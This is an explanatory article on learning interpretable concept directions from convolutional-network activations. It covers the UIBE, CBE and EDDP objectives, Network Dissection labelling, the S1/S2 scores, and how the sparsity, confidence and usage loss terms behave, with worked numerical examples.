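# Learning interpretable concept directions from neural network activations with sparsity and diversity objectives

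## Concept directions, and how they are found and scored

A neural network that classifies images processes each image in a series of stages, called layers. The numbers a layer produces for a given image are its activations. The network learns how to compute them during training, and a single activation often has no obvious meaning. Interpretability researchers try to work out what activations encode. A common working assumption is that a concept a person would recognise, such as "sky", "wheel" or "striped", corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that the more strongly part of an image shows sky, the further that part's activations lie along the "sky" direction. If researchers know this direction, they can look for where in an image the network detects sky and test whether sky affects its answer.

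Some methods find concept directions from examples that people have labelled. Others use only the activations and search for a set of directions that optimises an objective, such as one that favours few concepts per image patch. These methods need no labels, but sparse outputs alone do not guarantee that a direction means anything to a person or that the network uses it.

### Patches and detectors

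For each image, a chosen layer of a convolutional network outputs a block of numbers with H rows, W columns and D channels. Each channel is one neuron applied at every position in the H-by-W grid. D is 512 at the last convolutional layer of ResNet18, a small standard classifier, and 2,048 in the larger Inception-v3. The D numbers at grid position p form a point, x_p, in D-dimensional space. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) calls this point a patch embedding because it relates to a patch of the input image. A 7-by-7 grid gives 49 patch embeddings per image, so a few tens of thousands of unlabelled images give more than a million points.

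A concept detector is a linear classifier on these points. It has a direction w (a list of D numbers), a threshold b, and an output

y = σ(w·x − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If w has length 1, the dot product w·x measures how far the patch embedding x extends along w. The sigmoid function σ keeps y between 0 and 1. The detector accepts the patch when y is above 0.5, which happens exactly when w·x is greater than b.

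In a layer with only two channels, suppose the "sky" detector has w = (0.6, 0.8) and the "wheel" detector has w = (0.8, −0.6), both with b = 2. A patch of sky has the embedding (3, 4). Its dot product with the sky direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the sky output is σ(3), about 0.95. Its dot product with the wheel direction is 0, so the wheel output is σ(−2), about 0.12. A patch with a wheel in it, at (4, −3), gives the reverse, 0.12 for sky and 0.95 for wheel. An ordinary patch at (1, 1) gives 0.35 for sky and 0.14 for wheel, so neither concept is detected. The first channel is 3 for the sky patch and 4 for the wheel patch, so someone who inspected that neuron alone might well decide that it has no clear meaning, even though the layer represents both concepts along directions at an angle to the axes.

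The direction w is a decoding direction, meaning that we use it to read a concept out of an activation. The encoding direction is the direction in which the activation moves as the concept grows stronger. The two are the same in this example, but they can differ in other cases.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) credit its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. They count two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and object that a large share of this work assumes the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify a linear method.

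The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, is false, because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always exclude a failed feature from the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify the network, the layer, the feature and the data. One of their cases shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of a network that had learned from records of Othello games. The classifiers reached 99% accuracy for "my piece" against "your piece", but only 62–75% for "black piece" against "white piece". On its own, the second result would look like evidence against linear structure.

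The survey also separates two claims that much of the literature conflates: that a linear classifier can read a concept from a layer, and that the rest of the network uses that information. The first describes how the layer represents its input, and only an intervention on the activations can settle the second.

The broadest test so far in vision is *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026), which examined 46 image encoders on ten kinds of concept change, such as two to three, clean to dirty, or dry to wet. Within one kind of image, such as handwritten digits or photographs of raised fingers, it paired each image of a "two" with a similar image of a "three", subtracted the embeddings, and measured whether the differences pointed the same way. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Within a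 single kind of image, the differences almost always pointed the same way. For two to three, every combination of encoder and image kind beat a random baseline, but across kinds only 46.9% did. The figures within and across kinds were 97.8% and 18.3% for dry to wet, and 100% and 81.7% for ancient to modern.

Beating a random baseline is a modest standard, though. In one encoder trained on class labels, the counting similarities within one kind of image ranged from 0.45 to 0.59, far above chance but also far from a single clean direction. The test used one embedding per image, so it is only indirect evidence about patches. Still, it gives good reason to expect that one English word may correspond to several directions, such as one for "old" coins and another for "old" buildings. Any method that assigns a single direction to each word will miss this, and any score that counts words will treat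 the extra directions as duplicates.

### Learning directions from labelled examples

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use a simple procedure to find concept directions from labelled images. They collect images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. They run both sets through the network, record the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector. Some of their experiments needed only 30 images per concept, which they found with a search engine. They flattened the whole layer into one vector, so the direction applies to the whole image, not to a patch.

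They also warn that any set of images yields a vector, even a set chosen at random. To guard against meaningless vectors, they first score a concept's influence on a class such as "zebra" as the share of zebra images for which a small step along the concept vector raises the network's zebra output. They then retrain the vector, typically 500 times, against different random images, and keep the concept only if the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

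Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) developed the patch version at about the same time in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*. They took images in which people had outlined every object and part, and shrank the outlines to the size of the layer's grid to label every patch. A patch can have several labels, so they trained a separate classifier for each concept, with twenty negative patches for every positive one and extra rounds of training on the negatives that the classifier got wrong. This gave 660 directions from about 30,000 images. On held-out images, the mean average precision (a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1) was 0.78 for ResNet18 and 0.63 for the older AlexNet. They then used the directions to break predictions down into parts. In one example, "hedge" accounted for 21% of the evidence for "topiary garden", and the selected concepts left 46% unexplained.

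Supervised methods need images in which people have outlined the concepts. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, argue that annotation is most expensive when it has to cover every pixel, and that the expense returns with each new domain, since a concept set for street scenes is little use for classifiers of other kinds of images. They give no figures for the cost, but the argument is plausible without them. Whatever the budget, a supervised method finds only the concepts that someone thought to list. It also normally learns one direction per concept, although there is evidence that a concept can have several.

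### Searching without labels

Three simple ways to get directions without labels serve as baselines throughout this literature.

The natural basis consists of the directions of the individual channels. Using it means treating every neuron as a candidate concept detector, with no learning.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the patch embeddings vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. These directions summarize the data efficiently, but a direction of large variance need not correspond to a single concept, and PCA cannot recover concept directions that are not perpendicular to one another.

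Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) takes the table of activations, with one row per patch and one column per channel, and approximates it as the product of two non-negative tables. One lists the components, and the other gives the amount of each component in each patch. NMF requires non-negative activations, which rules out networks such as EfficientNet. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) add that NMF returns the natural basis when there are as many components as channels.

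The natural basis, whose axes are the individual neurons, is a stronger baseline than it looks. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) randomly rotated the 256 channels in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, so that each new axis mixed all the old ones. The next layer can undo this rotation, so no information is lost and the network's accuracy stays the same. But the number of distinct human concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%, and partial rotations produced smaller drops. Individual neurons therefore match human concepts much more often than random directions do, and an unsupervised method has to improve on them.

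Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction (UIBE), proposed by Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023), is based on the observation that a large set of good concept detectors would turn each image patch into a sparse list of yes/no outputs, nearly all of them "no". Suppose there are five detectors, for car, plane, sky, red and white. On a patch of a red car, only the car and red detectors should give positive outputs, because car, plane and sky exclude one another within a patch, and so do red and white. With hundreds of detectors, an even larger share of the outputs should be "no", because a patch carries only a few of all the labels that exist. *Decoder-as-a-Probe (2026)*, a paper on models that combine vision and language, similarly assumes that a network can hold more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions are nearly perpendicular and only a few are active at a time.

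UIBE looks for directions and thresholds that make the outputs sparse, in the hope that they correspond to concepts. The two-channel example shows how this can work without labels. With the raw channels as detectors and the same threshold of 2, the sky patch at (3, 4) gives outputs of 0.73 and 0.88, both of which count as positives. Rotating the pair of directions to match "sky" and "wheel" changes the outputs for the same patch to 0.95 and 0.12. A procedure that scores one clear positive above two moderate ones will make that rotation by itself.

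The reversal is a gamble all the same. Good detectors give sparse outputs, but it does not follow that detectors with sparse outputs are good. A set in which one detector accepts every patch and the rest accept none is as sparse as can be, and worthless. For this reason the objective combines several kinds of term:

- A sparsity term rewards a set in which few detectors are active on any one patch.
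- A confidence term pushes the outputs of the active detectors towards 1.
- Diversity terms keep the detectors from collapsing into one, either by requiring each to be active on some minimum share of the data or by keeping their directions apart.
- A margin term rewards a wide gap between the patches that a detector accepts and those that it rejects.

Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a small number of active units, pursue the same aim through reconstruction.

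### Giving the directions names

An unsupervised search returns a list of numbered directions. A person can find out what direction 212 responds to by looking at the patches on which its output is highest. For hundreds of directions, researchers mostly use Network Dissection, an automatic procedure that Bau and colleagues designed for single neurons but that works for any direction. It uses labels, but only to name and grade the directions after the search has finished.

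The labels come from Broden, a dataset the same group assembled by merging five existing collections. It has about 63,000 images labelled with 1,197 concepts, which cover scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

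For each detector, Network Dissection enlarges the grid of values w·x to the size of the image and keeps the pixels above a threshold. These pixels form the detector's mask. The procedure then compares the mask with the human mask of every concept, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in at least one mask),

with both counts summed over the dataset. Images without any label from the concept's category drop out of the sums. If a detector's mask covers 300 pixels, the human mask for "sky" covers 500, and they share 200, the union is 600 and the IoU is 0.33. The detector takes the label with the highest IoU.

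Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector for its concept when the IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two masks of equal size reach it when they share just under 8% of their pixels. Other thresholds change the number of detectors, but the ranking of different networks stayed stable in their tests. Among neurons whose meaning people could agree on, human raters found the automatic label descriptive for 71% at AlexNet's fifth layer but only 37% at its first. Labels written by humans scored 91% and 82% at those layers, respectively. Part of the gap at the first layer arises because Broden has few simple colours and textures. More generally, the procedure gives a poor score or a wrong name to a direction that matches a sensible concept outside the dataset.

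For neurons, Network Dissection sets the threshold so that the activation exceeds it at only 0.5% of all positions. If a concept such as "wall" fills 10% of the pixels, a mask that fills 0.5% cannot have an IoU above 0.05, even if every pixel in it shows a wall. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023) kept this rule for the natural basis but used learned thresholds for their own detectors, so some of any difference in IoU between the two may come from the thresholds rather than the directions.

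### Scoring a whole set

An IoU evaluates one detector, while S1 and S2, two scores by the same authors, evaluate a whole set without requiring a choice of IoU cut-off. Each detector gets its label from one part of Broden and its IoU from another. S1 is the number of detectors with an IoU of at least ξ, integrated over ξ from 0 to 1. S2 is the same integral for the number of distinct labels among those detectors.

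Suppose a set has three detectors. Two have the label "sky", with IoUs of 0.30 and 0.20, and the third has the label "wheel", with an IoU of 0.10.

| Cut-off ξ | Detectors that reach it | Distinct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| above 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the first three rows spans 0.10, so S1 = 0.10 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.60 and S2 = 0.10 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.40. S1 also equals the sum of the IoUs (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10), because each detector counts at every cut-off up to its own IoU. S2 equals the sum of the best IoU for each label (0.30 + 0.10), because a label counts at every cut-off up to its best detector's IoU. The second sky detector therefore adds 0.20 to S1 and nothing to S2.

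Ten copies of the better sky detector would have an S1 of 3.0, five times that of the mixed set, but an S2 of only 0.30. S2 is therefore the better guide to label diversity, the number of different human concepts that a set detects, although it also depends on the quality of the matches. It gives no credit for a second sky direction that covers a different sort of sky. Neither score is divided by the number of detectors, so that sets of different sizes can be compared in absolute terms. As a result, an extra detector can raise S1 but never lower it, however weak the detector is.

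Two further statistics need no labels. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) define coverage as the share of patches that at least one detector accepts, and redundancy as the average number of detectors that accept a patch. If three detectors are applied to four patches, and the patches are accepted by two, one, one and zero detectors, coverage is 75% and redundancy is (2 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 1.

They treat high coverage and low redundancy as signs of quality, which is reasonable within limits. A set that leaves half the patches unexplained is incomplete, and one that assigns thirty concepts to every patch is hard to read. But a single detector that accepts every patch also scores well, with perfect coverage and a redundancy of 1, even though it distinguishes nothing. A redundancy of 1 is also not obviously the right target, because a patch of a red car should activate at least two detectors, one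 for "red" and one for "car". When they trained detectors with human labels on ResNet18, redundancy was 3.08.

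## The sparsity and confidence terms

UIBE computes its sparsity and confidence terms for each patch from the outputs of all the detectors on that patch, y_1 to y_I. Together, the terms give a loss that is low when one detector is clearly active and the others are clearly inactive. Training adjusts the directions and thresholds to lower the average loss over all patches. UIBE uses as many detectors as the layer has dimensions, so I is 512 for the last convolutional layer of ResNet18.

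### Entropy as a measure of sparsity

Training cannot use the most obvious measure of sparsity, the number of detectors that accept the patch, because training adjusts directions in small steps and a small step usually leaves the count unchanged. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) makes the same objection to L0, the number of non-zero values in a list, because its derivative gives no information about how to improve.

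UIBE uses entropy instead, which changes smoothly. It first divides each output by the sum of all the outputs on the patch:

q_i = y_i / (y_1 + … + y_I).

The q values add up to 1, so they can be treated as shares. Their entropy, in bits, is

H(q) = −Σ q_i log2 q_i,

and the sparsity term is the average of H(q) over all patches. If k detectors have equal outputs and the rest have none, H(q) is log2 k, which is 0 bits for one detector, 1 bit for two and 2 bits for four. The maximum for 512 detectors is 9 bits. UIBE starts close to that maximum, because its initial settings give a detector an output of about 0.47 on a patch with an average projection, so at first nearly every detector is undecided about nearly every patch.

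The sparsity term is not enough on its own. Because it is computed after dividing the outputs by their sum, a set of detectors could have a very good sparsity score and never detect anything. Take three detectors with outputs y = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). These already add up to 1, so q is the same list, and its entropy is about 0.57 bits. Now multiply all three outputs by 0.35, the factor that Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023) use in their illustration. The outputs become (0.315, 0.0175, 0.0175), but the division cancels the factor, so q and its entropy stay the same. The first detector accepted the patch before the scaling, but now none does, since no output exceeds 0.5.

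A better measure of sparsity would not have avoided this. Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures against six criteria, most of which come from the study of income inequality. One criterion is that multiplying every value by the same constant should not change the sparsity, just as making everyone ten times richer does not change inequality. Only the Gini index met all six criteria, and it would also give the two lists above the same score. Ignoring scale is sensible in a measure of sparsity, but the absolute size of a concept detector's output matters because the detector has a fixed acceptance level of 0.5.

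### The confidence term

UIBE restores the absolute scale with the confidence term, which is the average over patches of

C = −Σ q_i log2 y_i.

The confidence term differs from the entropy only in using the logarithm of the raw output y_i instead of the share q_i. Each detector contributes −log2 y_i, weighted by its share q_i of the patch's total output. The value of −log2 y_i is 0 when the output is 1 and grows as the output falls.

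The two terms are closely related. Write s for the sum of the outputs, so that y_i = s × q_i. Then

C = −Σ q_i log2 (s × q_i) = −Σ q_i log2 q_i − log2 s × Σ q_i = H(q) − log2 s,

because the shares add up to 1. The confidence term is the entropy minus the logarithm of the very sum that the division removed. For the original list, s is 1 and C is 0.57. For the shrunken list, s is 0.35, log2 s is −1.51, and C rises to 2.08.

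Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023) chose a logarithm because it gives a strong gradient even when the best output is far below 0.5, where the sigmoid is almost flat. If the term rewarded a high y directly, a detector with an output of 0.05 would have a gradient of only about 0.05 with respect to w·x. With the logarithm, the gradient is about 1.4 for a detector that accounts for nearly all of the patch's output, so training can revive that detector.

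The confidence term cannot replace the sparsity term, because it doesn't limit how many detectors are fully on. No part of the sum in C can be negative, so C is zero only when every detector outputs exactly 0 or 1. One detector at 1 and the rest at 0 meets this condition, and so do all 512 at 1.

UIBE gives the sparsity term a weight of 2 and the confidence term a weight of 5. Since H(q) = C + log2 s, the combined cost of a patch is

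2H(q) + 5C = 7C + 2 log2 s.

The first part measures how far the outputs are from fully on or fully off, and the second measures their total. When k detectors are fully on and the rest are fully off, C is 0 and s is k, so the penalty is 2 log2 k.

| Outputs | Sum s | Sparsity term H(q) | Confidence term C | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 4.0 |
| 0.315, 0.0175, 0.0175 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 2.08 | 11.6 |
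| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.58 | 1 | 8.2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.58 | 0 | 3.2 |

The weight of 5 does not appear in 2 log2 k because, among definite answers, only the sparsity weight determines the penalty for an extra positive. Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens (2024), in *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers*, which introduced UIBE's successor CBE, searched for better weights on benchmarks with human labels. They chose 2.6 for sparsity and 2.8 for confidence on ResNet18, and 3.7 and 6.7 on VGG16BN, another image classifier. Under the tuned weights, a second positive therefore adds a penalty of 2.6 or 3.7. The weight of the usage term, which keeps detectors from going unused, barely changed from its original 5, so the tuned objectives do penalize patches with several positives more heavily.

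### The cost of weak outputs

A sigmoid never reaches 0, so the small outputs of hundreds of detectors can add up. Suppose that one of 512 detectors has an output of 0.95 on a patch and the other 511 have outputs of 0.01. Only one detector is clearly on, but the small outputs sum to 5.11, more than five times the large one, and the entropy is 8.2 bits out of a possible 9. If the small outputs fall to 0.0001, the entropy drops to 0.75 bits. Two detectors fully on, with all the others fully off, would have an entropy of 1 bit. Small outputs can therefore increase the loss far more than a second label would, and much of the two terms' effect in training must be to reduce them.

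The background also affects which directions have the lower cost. In the earlier two-channel example, with the published weights, the combined cost averaged over the sky and wheel patches is 2.4 for the raw channels and 3.0 for the concept directions. The concept directions have the higher cost because their weaker output, 0.12, is not low enough. If the sigmoid is twice as steep, so that every w·x − b is doubled, the cost falls to 1.3 for the raw channels and 0.8 for the concept directions. UIBE learns the steepness together with the directions, so training can reach this steeper sigmoid, but a steeper sigmoid has a narrower margin, which the margin term penalises.

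### Patches with two true labels, or none

The combined loss is lowest when exactly one detector accepts each patch, but real patches often belong to more than one concept. A patch from the door of a red car is both "car" and "red", so perfect detectors for these two concepts would both accept it. The loss would then be 2, which is higher than if one of them wrongly rejected the patch.

Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023) reply that concepts fall into groups whose members exclude one another, such as objects and colours, so a good set of detectors gives one positive per group. But the loss computes a single entropy over all the detectors, so it is lowest when each patch has only one positive rather than one per group. Computing a separate entropy within each group would fix this, but without labels nobody knows which detectors belong to the same group.

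In practice the penalty is less severe than the minimum suggests. Suppose the "car" detector is fully on and the "red" detector has an output of y. The combined cost is 0 at y = 0 and 2 at y = 1, but it peaks at about 3.6 in between, at y = 0.37. Gradient descent on this patch therefore pushes "red" down if its output is below 0.37 and up towards 1 if it is above. A second label that is already above this turning point can survive, even though the cost would be lower without it. With the weights that the 2024 search found for ResNet18, the turning point rises to 0.47. Each direction is fitted to a million patches at once, so this single-patch example is only a guide to training.

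More worryingly, the objective may reward the wrong concepts. Suppose a layer represents car, plane, red and white along four perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 when present, and the dataset contains red cars, white cars, red planes and white planes. Four detectors for the single concepts would give two positives on every patch, for a loss of 2. A different detector could have a direction with components 0.85 for car, 0.15 for plane, 0.35 for red and −0.35 for white. The projection onto this direction is 1.21 for a red car, 0.5 for a white car or a red plane, and −0.21 for a white plane, so with a threshold of 0.85 the detector is positive only for red cars. Three similar directions, all perpendicular to this one and to each other, pick out the other combinations. Each patch then has one positive, and with a steep enough sigmoid the loss approaches 0.

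So the sparsity and confidence terms favour one detector for "red car" over separate detectors for "red" and "car", and requiring perpendicular directions does not prevent this. The margin term favours the single concepts, because the gap between accepted and rejected patches is 1 for them and 0.71 for the combinations. The number of detectors needed also limits the preference for combinations, since ten objects and ten colours need 20 single detectors but 100 combined ones. Common combinations could still get their own detectors. Network Dissection would probably label a "red car" detector "car", although the detector would miss most cars, which is consistent with the low recall of these methods.

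Wholes and their parts are a harder case, because a wheel patch may also be a car patch, and the two concepts do not belong to separate, independent groups as colours and objects do. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023) state that their method does not handle this case, but add that parts, such as car doors and car wheels, do exclude one another. A set of detectors for parts alone would therefore fit the objective well. If the set included both parts and wholes, the objective would penalise every overlap, and the penalty would be lowest if the "car" detector responded only to car patches that no part detector responded to.

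How often patches have several true labels depends on the labels. The unsupervised method of Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025), Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs (EDDP), produced 512 detectors on ResNet18 with a redundancy of 1.28, against 3.08 for detectors trained with human labels for the same concepts. Some of the extra acceptances are mistakes, but the difference is so large that mistakes probably don't explain all of it. Scene names are one source of overlap, because a patch of road in a street photograph is correctly both "road" and "street". EDDP's redundancy is close to what its objective rewards, but probably well below the number of labels people would give.

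The terms also assume that every patch shows at least one concept. In the two-channel example, the ordinary patch, with outputs of 0.35 and 0.14, has a combined loss of 11.1, compared with 3.0 for the sky patch. The higher loss is deliberate, because Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023) want at least one detector to accept each patch. But some patches may be blurred or show nothing in particular, and the objective still favours detectors that accept them. This can make a detector look meaningless to a person, or make an otherwise clear concept harder to recognise.

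### Focal Sparsity Loss

The plain sparsity term averages over all patches, so its pressure on difficult patches is diluted when most patches are easy. Suppose that nine patches out of ten have one detector fully on, and the tenth has four. The entropies are 0 for the nine and 2 bits for the tenth, and the average is only 0.2. EDDP replaces this average with a weighted one, the Focal Sparsity Loss:

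L = Σ θ_p H(q_p) / Σ θ_p,

where both sums run over patches p, and the weight θ_p is larger for patches that more detectors share. To calculate the weight, EDDP first estimates the largest share on the patch with a smooth formula:

R = Σ q_i^(ν+1) / Σ q_i^ν.

This is an average of the shares in which large shares count more, and ν (at least 1) controls how much more. For q = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and ν = 2, R is 0.895, very close to the true maximum of 0.9. If k detectors have equal shares, R is exactly 1/k. The weight is then

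θ_p = 1 − R^μ,

where μ is another positive constant. With μ = 2, the weight is 0 for a patch with one active detector, 0.75 for two and 0.94 for four. In the example with ten patches, the nine easy ones drop out of both sums, and the loss is 2 bits. It stays at 2 until the tenth patch itself improves.

UIBE forces its directions to be perpendicular, but EDDP does not. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) introduced the new loss to keep the detectors interpretable without that constraint. In their ablations, the loss mainly improved label diversity rather than reducing the number of detectors per patch.

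The weight depends only on the shares, so, like the entropy, it ignores the overall size of the outputs. The shrunken list (0.315, 0.0175, 0.0175) gets the same low weight as the original, about 0.2, although no detector accepts that patch. The weight also cannot distinguish uncertain detector outputs from a patch that has several correct labels. A red car patch with two correct positives counts as a difficult case and gets a higher weight in the loss. Focal weighting therefore makes the method depend more heavily on the assumption of one concept per patch.

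EDDP keeps the confidence term but uses it as a limit, requiring its average to be at most 0.8 in the experiments on real networks. A patch with one active detector at 0.57 and no background would just meet this limit, since −log2 0.57 ≈ 0.8, and 0.57 is barely above the acceptance level of 0.5. UIBE keeps pushing the winning detector's output towards 1 throughout training, whereas EDDP stops once the average meets the limit and then optimizes only its other terms.

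### Other ways to ask for sparsity

Entropy is one of several measures in use, and the alternatives constrain different things. Most of these alternatives come from work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose units are called latents.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the shares | How evenly one patch's output is spread over the detectors | The total output, which can be tiny |
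| L0 | How many values are not zero | The size of those values |
| L1 | The total of all values on one input | How that total is spread |
| TopK | Nothing; it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero | The size of the k values, and which latents supply them |
| Target activation rate | Each unit's average output over the whole dataset | How many units are active on any one input |

L1 and entropy are almost opposites in what they distinguish. A list with one detector at 1 and nine at 0 has the same total as a list with ten detectors at 0.1 each, so L1 scores them equally, while the entropy is 0 bits for the first and 3.3 bits for the second. L1 does separate the original list from the shrunken one, but it gives the better score to the shrunken list, where nothing is detected. L1 is lowest when every detector is at 0, so it is useful only alongside a term that requires detectors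 to be active. In an SAE, that term is the reconstruction error.

An L1 penalty can fall without the latents becoming any sparser. Halving every latent and doubling the length of every direction used for reconstruction leaves the result unchanged but halves the penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that the usual remedy is to fix the length of those directions at 1. L1 also reduces the latents that should be active, an error known as shrinkage. UIBE is less prone to both problems because a sigmoid output cannot exceed 1. A patch deep inside the "sky" region adds no more to the penalty than one moderately past the threshold, whereas under L1 a stronger latent always adds more.

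TopK avoids the sparsity penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the model keeps the k largest latents, sets the others to zero, and is trained on reconstruction error alone. The researcher therefore chooses the number of active latents directly, and no penalty shrinks their values. The drawback is that k is the same for every input, so an image of a blank wall gets as many latents as an image of a crowded street.

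TopK would not help UIBE choose directions, because any set of directions, even a random one, has k largest outputs on each patch and so satisfies the rule before training begins. An SAE can treat sparsity as a fixed rule because it learns where the directions should point by reducing reconstruction error. UIBE has no reconstruction error, so most of its information about the directions has to come from how sparse and definite the outputs are, which makes the exact form of its sparsity measure very important.

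The target activation rate is an older idea. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of methods by which networks learn features, describes a penalty that pushes each unit's average output towards a fixed value ρ, such as 0.05:

−ρ log h − (1 − ρ) log (1 − h),

where h is the unit's average output. The penalty is lowest when h equals ρ. The review remarks that few papers on sparse autoencoders used L1 at the time, and that nobody had yet compared the options clearly.

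A correct average does not guarantee sparse outputs on each patch. Twenty detectors that are each active on 5% of patches could divide the dataset so that each patch has one positive. They could also all be active on the same 5% and leave the other 95% unexplained, or output 0.05 on every patch and detect nothing. The target rate does penalise a detector that never fires or one that fires on everything, whereas UIBE's sparsity and confidence terms penalise neither.

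## The diversity terms

The sparsity and confidence terms are both at their minimum, zero, when one detector outputs 1 on every patch and the other 511 output 0. Diversity terms are meant to rule out this collapse, but the literature uses "diversity" for three different properties:

- Usage: every detector accepts some minimum share of the patches.
- Separation: the directions point different ways.
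- Label diversity: between them, the detectors match many different human concepts.

Researchers ultimately want label diversity, which S2 measures, but computing S2 requires human labels. Usage and separation depend only on the outputs and the directions, so researchers can train for those two without supervision and hope that label diversity follows.

Well-separated directions can still go unused. A set of 512 perpendicular directions is perfectly separated even if the thresholds are so high that no patch reaches them. A set can also have good usage and good separation while half of its detectors respond to different kinds of sky. The sparsity term helps somewhat, because two exact copies of a detector always accept the same patches, and with UIBE's published weights the loss for each of those patches is then 2 higher. But the term does not penalize two similar directions that divide the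 patches of one concept between them.

### Keeping every detector in use

Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023) point out that unused detectors make the sparsity term easier to satisfy. An output near 0 adds almost nothing to the entropy, so training can reduce the entropy by switching detectors off. (Such detectors are similar to dead latents in a sparse autoencoder, which no input activates.) UIBE counters this with the usage term, which the paper calls the Inactive Classifier Loss.

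Let a_i be the average of y_i^γ over all patches, and let m_i be the minimum share of the patches that detector i should accept. The loss is

L = average over detectors of max(0, m_i − a_i) / m_i.

The term is 0 when every detector reaches its minimum and 1 when all outputs are zero. A detector that reaches a quarter of its minimum contributes 0.75.

The exponent γ, which is 2.5 in UIBE's ablations, discounts intermediate outputs. An output of 0.95 counts as 0.88 of a patch, and an output of 0.5 as only 0.18. This makes it harder to meet the minimum with weak outputs, but a detector with an output of 0.08 on every patch still meets a minimum of 0.18% without accepting any. The usage term therefore relies on the sparsity term, which heavily penalises a background of weak outputs, to prevent this.

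UIBE originally sorted the detectors into groups with different minimums. A detector with weight ω had the minimum

m = ωτ / (sum of the weights of all detectors),

where τ is the share of the dataset that all the minimums add up to. With τ = 0.7 and two groups of 256 detectors, weighted 1 and 2, the minimums are 0.09% and 0.18%. Four groups with weights from 1 to 4 give a range from 0.05% to 0.22%. In principle this leaves room for both rare and common concepts, but the number of groups barely changed S1 or S2. A single group was slightly better on ResNet18 and four groups were slightly better on VGG16BN. In CBE, Doumanoglou and colleagues (2024) therefore dropped the groups and gave every detector the same minimum, τ/I.

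They searched for good settings and chose τ = 0.9 for ResNet18 and 0.95 for VGG16BN. With 512 detectors and τ = 0.9, each detector must accept at least 0.9/512 of the patches, or about 0.18%. In a dataset of a million patches, that is at least 1,758 patches.

This rule leaves little room for common concepts. If every patch had exactly one positive, as the sparsity term prefers, the average detector would accept 1/512 of the data, or 0.195%. The minimum is 90% of that average, so once every detector has its minimum, only a tenth of the data is left for concepts that are more common than the rest. A single concept that fills 10% of all patches would use up nearly all of it. The easiest way to satisfy both terms is to split common concepts among several detectors of similar size. Allowing more than one positive per patch loosens this limit but reduces sparsity, and some pressure towards equal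 shares remains.

Rare concepts have the opposite problem. Suppose lighthouses appear in 100 images and fill five patches in each. A perfect lighthouse detector would accept only 500 patches, or 0.05% of a million, which is far below its minimum. With the tuned ResNet18 weights, each additional patch it accepts lowers the usage term by 4.8/0.9 = 5.3, while a second positive raises the sparsity term by 2.6 on the same scale. The detector therefore lowers the loss by accepting 1,258 patches that show no lighthouse, even if other detectors already accept all of them. Only 28% of its accepted patches would then show lighthouses. A linear detector can't pick its extra patches freely, so it would probably broaden to detect something like "tower". The search that chose τ = 0.9 used benchmarks with human labels, so harm to unlabeled concepts could not have affected the choice.

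### What happens without the usage term

Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023) tested the term by setting its weight to zero. They trained on ResNet18 and VGG16BN with three weights for the margin term, and all six learned sets of directions had a much lower S1 than the natural basis. Their S2 was slightly higher than that of the natural basis on ResNet18 and no higher on VGG16BN.

They then restored the usage term and tried τ at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. S1 was well above the natural basis's score on both networks at every value. S2 was clearly above the natural basis's score on ResNet18 and roughly matched it on VGG16BN. Larger values of τ helped on VGG16BN and made little difference on ResNet18.

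S1 is probably low without the usage term because detectors that accept nothing have empty masks and an IoU of 0, so they add nothing to S1. The detector sets with and without the term both use learned thresholds, so they can be compared more directly with each other than with the natural basis, whose thresholds are set by a different rule. The result is strong evidence that the usage term produces more working detectors. The evidence that it produces more distinct labels is weaker, because on VGG16BN it only brought S2 back to about the level of the natural basis.

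### An upper limit

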